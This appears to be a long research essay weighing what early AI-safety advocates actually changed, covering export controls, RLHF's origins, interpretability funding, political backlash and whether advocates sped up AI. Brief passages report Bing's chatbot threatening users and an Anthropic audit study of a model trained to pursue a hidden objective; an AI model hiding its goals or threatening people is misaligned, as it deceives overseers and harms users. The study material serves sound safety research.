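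Export controls on models went furthest, but they were also reversed soonest. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule would have covered the weights of the most capable closed models, but Trump's officials abolished it before companies had to comply. They then restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 and relented within three weeks. So an idea gets considered when an institution has its own strong reason to support it, but others with reasons to oppose it can easily prevail. Sceptics who say that governments would have acted anyway tend to consider only the reasons governments had to act.

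The two partial successes in the weak group are better evidence of what the advocates contributed. The campaign group Encode co-sponsored California's 2025 law on frontier models, which includes incident reporting. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the National Science Foundation (NSF) programme that awarded grants for safe AI. Without these advocates, California might have had no reporting rule for frontier models, and the grants would probably have been smaller or gone to something else. Muehlhauser's list can't have prompted the NSF programme, which was announced shortly before the list was published. The same advocates also suffered a defeat in California, where the governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

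### Would companies have trained models on human feedback anyway?

Some technical safety work falls between the two columns because it also makes products better. The best-documented example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that henryaj blamed in an essay for helping to start the AI race. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model then learns to give answers that the second scores highly.

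Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017, writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that somebody was definitely going to do it sooner or later. He says his team did it before it mattered commercially, and that others would have done it once it did. He thinks John Schulman, whose OpenAI team he believes built ChatGPT, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded and found RLHF or something equally good. But most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements.

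Christiano still thinks starting early on RLHF was worth it, because he wanted to move on to harder methods that build on it, such as having AI systems help people judge answers they can't check alone. The counterargument he finds most convincing is that those harder methods didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected useful results from models that turned out to be about a hundred times too small, so he could perhaps have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else.

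Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought human feedback was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He denied that the method was inevitable, because no other company focused on making AI more capable had built its own version before ChatGPT came out, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. He considered Schulman a poor example of a replacement because safety was among his motives too. Habryka also recalled safety researchers telling him that their work on RLHF would make a real difference but would not speed up commercial AI.

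Work by a team with no connection to Christiano would be better evidence for his view. DeepMind announced Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, two months before ChatGPT, but one of its senior researchers, Geoffrey Irving, had led the language-model version of the work at OpenAI. Earlier academic work supports Christiano's view better. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had trained simple agents on human ratings by 2008, so the basic idea did not depend on people who worried about advanced AI.

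Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about how much RLHF mattered. Christiano thought that ordinary training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT stood out mainly because OpenAI had trained it to converse with ordinary users and made it easy to try, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had already become. He cited comparisons of two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, that showed real but modest differences, though the models may also have learned from different data. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some of its users in February 2023. One writer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, which would mean that RLHF made the difference between a usable product and an unusable one. Another reader replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, arguing that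 older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as much.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they put numbers on their views. Habryka estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made $10 billion 2% to 5% of the total, and Christiano was happy to accept that. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Christiano put the effect of his own work between 2017 and 2020 at a few days.

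One reader argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF achieved nothing if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that this is the main kind of effect anyone has in science and engineering. He is right that the reader's argument ignores the possibility that his work made RLHF arrive sooner. But his answer applies equally to the harm and the benefit, so it cannot show which was larger.

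OpenAI first made language models trained this way generally available in January 2022. If a commercial team had started after GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020 and needed two to three years, customers would have had such models between mid-2022 and mid-2023. That suggests a speed-up of roughly six to eighteen months for the method, though much less for AI as a whole.

### Who wanted to look inside the models?

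The commenter who replied to Matthews's essay made a similar claim about interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. They argued that companies would have paid for this research anyway because customers dislike black boxes.

Some interpretability research certainly didn't need the advocates. By 2009, academics were producing pictures of what individual artificial neurons respond to. In 2017 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme on explainable AI, because soldiers need to know when to trust a machine. But most of this work tried to explain single decisions, for example by showing which parts of a photograph led a system to identify a tank. A bank that has to justify refusing a loan wants that sort of explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computation inside a model, which might reveal that the model is hiding something.

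Matthews credits Chris Olah with more or less founding that second kind of research and naming it. Olah was an early advocate who co-wrote a 2016 paper on safety problems with Amodei and Christiano. He also worked almost continuously for companies, first Google, then OpenAI, then Anthropic, which he co-founded. His career supports both sides, because companies did pay for the work, but they were paying someone who already wanted to do it.

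Companies still pay for much of the research on interpretability. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own teams, and Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's, used to work with Olah. In 2025 investors put $50 million into Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools. Anthropic was one of the investors, but most of the money came from ordinary venture capital, which is decent evidence of a commercial motive by then. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 also proposed a research programme led by DARPA.

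Companies with similar customers do different amounts of interpretability research, which suggests that customer demand isn't the main reason for it. Another participant in the discussion of Matthews's essay counted citations to companies' recent interpretability papers and found Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, with everyone else far behind. This ranking roughly matched an outside rating of how seriously the companies take safety. The count was crude, and Google would publish a lot on almost any AI subject. Still, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI to some of the most cautious customers in the world, and those customers' dislike of black boxes has not made either company a leader in interpretability.

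The commercial value of the work is also less obvious than the commenter assumed. In 2025 DeepMind's team reported that a popular interpretability tool was worse at spotting harmful requests than a much simpler method, and the team moved effort elsewhere. Anthropic had more encouraging results when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find that objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed. But one of the successful teams had no interpretability tools and found the objective by searching the training data.

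A company that cared only about sales would have had good reason to wait for better results. Without the early advocates, tools for explaining a model's individual decisions would probably exist in much the same form, while mechanistic interpretability would be perhaps two to four years behind and much smaller. Records of how Google and OpenAI justified Olah's early budgets would help test this estimate. If managers approved those budgets in the hope of better products, the delay would probably have been shorter.

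## Did early advocacy ever hold back the action it wanted?

Early advocates could have had a negative effect, though the estimates so far mostly assume that it was zero at worst. A security official might reject a good measure because they dislike its supporters. A government might not take on a job because a philanthropy is already paying for it. Advocates may also have helped start the companies that build dangerous AI, which would leave less time to prepare.

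### Guilt by association

In November 2025, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), David Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on the "Doomer Industrial Complex", his name for a network of groups that effective altruist donors had supported with more than $1 billion. As evidence, he cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors talk about. If Sacks were right, the donors would have increased public demand for regulation rather than held it back.

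Association with early advocates held back a safeguard only if an official who would otherwise have supported it opposed it because those advocates wanted it. A possible example is the order that Trump cancelled in May 2026, which an unnamed source called "just something doomers wanted". But the same source told Axios that Sacks "hated" the order and that the main reason for the delay was Trump's dislike of regulation in general. Sacks also had practical objections to licensing and to the tests, which he feared would slow down releases, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who thought the order worth having, accepted that someone could sincerely think a 90-day wait would do more harm than good.

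Kahn adds that Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and had reportedly indicated he wouldn't oppose it. He presumably knew by then who supported it, so their support does not easily explain his change of mind. Even if resentment of "doomers" explains everything he did, the result was a 12-day delay and the loss of 60 days of early access to each model.

The appointment of CAISI's director is a clearer example. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and then replaced him with Chris Fall. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. The department said only that it had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall resigned in July, so CAISI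 may have lost a director who would have stayed longer. But CAISI signed agreements with three more companies in early May, so the change did not stop its work.

Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon, so Burns's ties to the company were also a problem for a reason unrelated to AI safety. In February, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", in a statement reprinted in the forum post *Department of War*. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that talks had failed because it wanted to rule out two uses of its model, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A company with no links to effective altruism would probably also have angered the Pentagon by refusing those uses.

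Hostility to Anthropic may even have led to more government control of AI. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the June ban on foreign access to Anthropic's best models partly to personality clashes, and quotes a source saying the company and the administration "speak in different languages". The White House also complained, on security grounds, that Anthropic had given access to Mythos to an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

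Press exposés of the congressional fellows could have made their causes unpopular too. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* connected them to chip controls. One fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, and a third had worked in Senator Jim Banks's office before he introduced the GAIN AI Act. But Banks led the push for an even stricter chip bill in 2026, which suggests that such stories did not do much damage.

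These examples are limited because an official who quietly dropped an idea to avoid association with its supporters would leave no public record. On the available evidence, American model testing has lost one director and perhaps a few weeks because of its association with early advocates.

### The same measures under another name

In his Paris speech of February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, according to The Spectator's transcript, *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. But Fox News reports that he also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, which is the purpose of lab security and much of the purpose of chip controls. Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The order Trump eventually signed in June 2026 had "innovation and security" in its title.

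Some of the people asking for these measures were also new. Steve Bannon's letter asking for compulsory testing came from Humans First, a conservative group chaired by Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) traces the group's origins to the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction declaration. Sacks noticed the connection and attacked Humans First as a front for effective altruists, so the new name did not fully protect it from that charge.

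But conservatives had their own concerns. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a 2025 letter in which 17 Republican governors objected to a plan to stop states from regulating AI. Kahn cites a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, though the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such tests, published the poll.

Attacks on the advocates continued while the government adopted more of their language. In mid-September 2026, Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had prompted new calls for reform (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Two weeks later, the White House issued its order on super intelligence.

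Relabeling a measure does seem to undo some of the backlash, but it can also change what the measure covers. The June order, for instance, covers hacking but not loss of control. When Britain renamed its institute, it also said the institute would not focus on bias. The "security" label works best for the parts of a measure that security officials would have wanted anyway.

### Leaving the work to a philanthropy

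Suppose a philanthropy spends $10 million a year on testing AI models, and a government programme would provide testing worth $50 million a year. If the philanthropy's work reduces the chance of the government programme by more than 20 percentage points, it does more harm than good. Showing that this has happened would require something like a budget request that officials withdrew because a philanthropy was already paying for the testing.

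The congressional fellowships could plausibly have held back action, because a senator who can borrow an expert for free has less reason to seek a bigger staff budget. But Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, long before the Horizon Institute began placing fellows, so the fellowships did not cause the shortage of experts. Some offices later paid for experts themselves. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its AI fellow full-time, as Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and the two fellows who had worked on export controls were offered government jobs.

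British model testing is also evidence against the idea that early work crowded out government action. ARC Evals was already examining models when Britain set up its taskforce, and the government hired ARC Evals as a partner instead of leaving the work to it.

A newer worry is that donations from Anthropic's staff could become the main income of the groups meant to oversee the company. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* compares this to regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it supervises. Other funders might then stay away because the field seems to have plenty of money, just when it most needs independent support. This is a prediction, since much of the expected money has not yet arrived.

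### Did fear of catastrophe displace nearer harms?

Critics more often complain that the advocates drew attention away from other problems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress tends to give a technology issue "one shot" before moving on. If lawmakers use that chance on runaway AI, they may never get to discrimination or privacy.

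*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes a more theoretical argument. Longtermists multiply a small probability of extinction by the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and the result outweighs almost any harm to people alive now. This method tends to undervalue violations of dignity or rights, which are hard to express as numbers. It also narrows the choice of solutions, because policymakers who assume that superintelligence is coming ask how to align it with human values and stop asking which AI systems people want and who should control them.

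The AlgorithmWatch paper also argues that the method leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Rights violations could weaken democracy, and weakened democracies might fail to cooperate against a later threat, but this chain is harder to model than a runaway machine. Companies, meanwhile, can fund research into extinction risk without changing a profitable product. The paper cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research as evidence of where money goes.

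That figure shows how one funder spent its money. Advocacy displaced work on nearer harms only if the money or attention would otherwise have gone there, and Open Philanthropy might have spent the money on malaria instead. Loi and colleagues themselves say that the neglect of complicated causal chains needs empirical research.

The best experimental evidence suggests that reading about existential risk doesn't distract the public from current harms. Hoes and Gilardi found that it made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiment, points out that concern about existential risk could still draw funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from those harms.

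The policy record doesn't show a clear trade-off either. Biden's 2023 order dealt with civil rights as well as model testing, and Congress passed a law on deepfakes before any law requiring tests of frontier models. Britain is the critics' best example, because its taskforce turned to catastrophic risks and the institute later dropped bias from its work. But the original plan for the taskforce was mostly about building and using AI, so the advocates largely displaced industrial policy there.

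### Did the advocates bring the danger closer?

The charge that early advocates sped up AI development is more serious, because it concerns the companies themselves. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a conference organised by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped to found OpenAI in 2015, partly out of fear that Google would control advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy was an early donor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) names Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, among Anthropic's early investors. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Altman may have wanted to provoke a critic, but he was in a good position to know why OpenAI began.

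Moskovitz told Politico that he invested in Anthropic to promote safety and would put any profits into philanthropy. This is a defense of his motives, and it leaves open whether his money did harm. To prove that it did, critics would need to show that capable AI would otherwise have come later and that people would have used the extra time well.

The usual reply is that others were pursuing the same technology. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed that same year that AI models improve predictably with more data. Google also built chatbots before ChatGPT but did not release them to the public. The donors' money was small compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft had put into OpenAI by 2023, though Microsoft could invest in OpenAI only because it already existed.

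*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the related claim that talk of extinction attracted investment by making AI sound powerful. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success increased both investment and fear. This is a good answer to the claim about talk, but it does not settle whether ChatGPT would have appeared in 2022 without the people who founded OpenAI.

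### A quiet AGI

The "quiet AGI" thought experiment imagines a world where Yudkowsky never spoke to Bostrom, Altman or DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and nobody took AGI seriously outside science fiction. In that world, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Google, Microsoft and Chinese companies develop language models as dull office software, and nobody spends much to enlarge them or train them on human preferences. When the software fails, companies add monitoring tools and continue.

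Around 2026 these companies discover how much larger models can do. They have cheap chips, plenty of cash and no tradition of worrying about safety, so they catch up very quickly. By 2028 AI is running much of the economy, and people have only just begun to ask whether they can control it. Some invented dates show the trade-off:

| | With early advocates | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Companies start building very large models | 2020 | 2024 |
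| Models become dangerous | 2028 | 2029 |
| Years of visible progress beforehand | 8 | 5 |

In this example, the advocates made the danger arrive a year earlier but gave the world three more years of warning.

The story's author admits that it is not evidence. Its fast ending also assumes that the Dutch company ASML licensed its chipmaking technology to other firms, allowing chip production to expand rapidly, which has little to do with the advocates. One critic expects that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or a direct replacement would have looked much like ours by 2025, with AI six months to a year behind and less work on safety. The critic argues that thinking machines were already familiar from films and philosophy classes, computers were getting faster, and other people would have introduced founders to investors. The author answers that founders' beliefs shape what companies build,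 and that societies have neglected workable technologies before, as they did solar power for decades.

The critic's guess is more plausible than a delay of many years, given what Google and Baidu had published by 2017. But even a year matters for work that cannot speed up when AI progress does, such as building data centres that can keep out foreign spies. Governments, however, mostly respond to alarming models. If those models had arrived a year later, much of the response would have too, and nobody would have been better prepared.

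Lab security gives a rough idea of the balance. If early advocates made dangerous models arrive a year sooner, but also led companies to adopt the goal of stopping states from stealing their models about two years sooner, then companies adopted that goal at least a year further ahead of the danger than they otherwise would have. None has achieved it yet.
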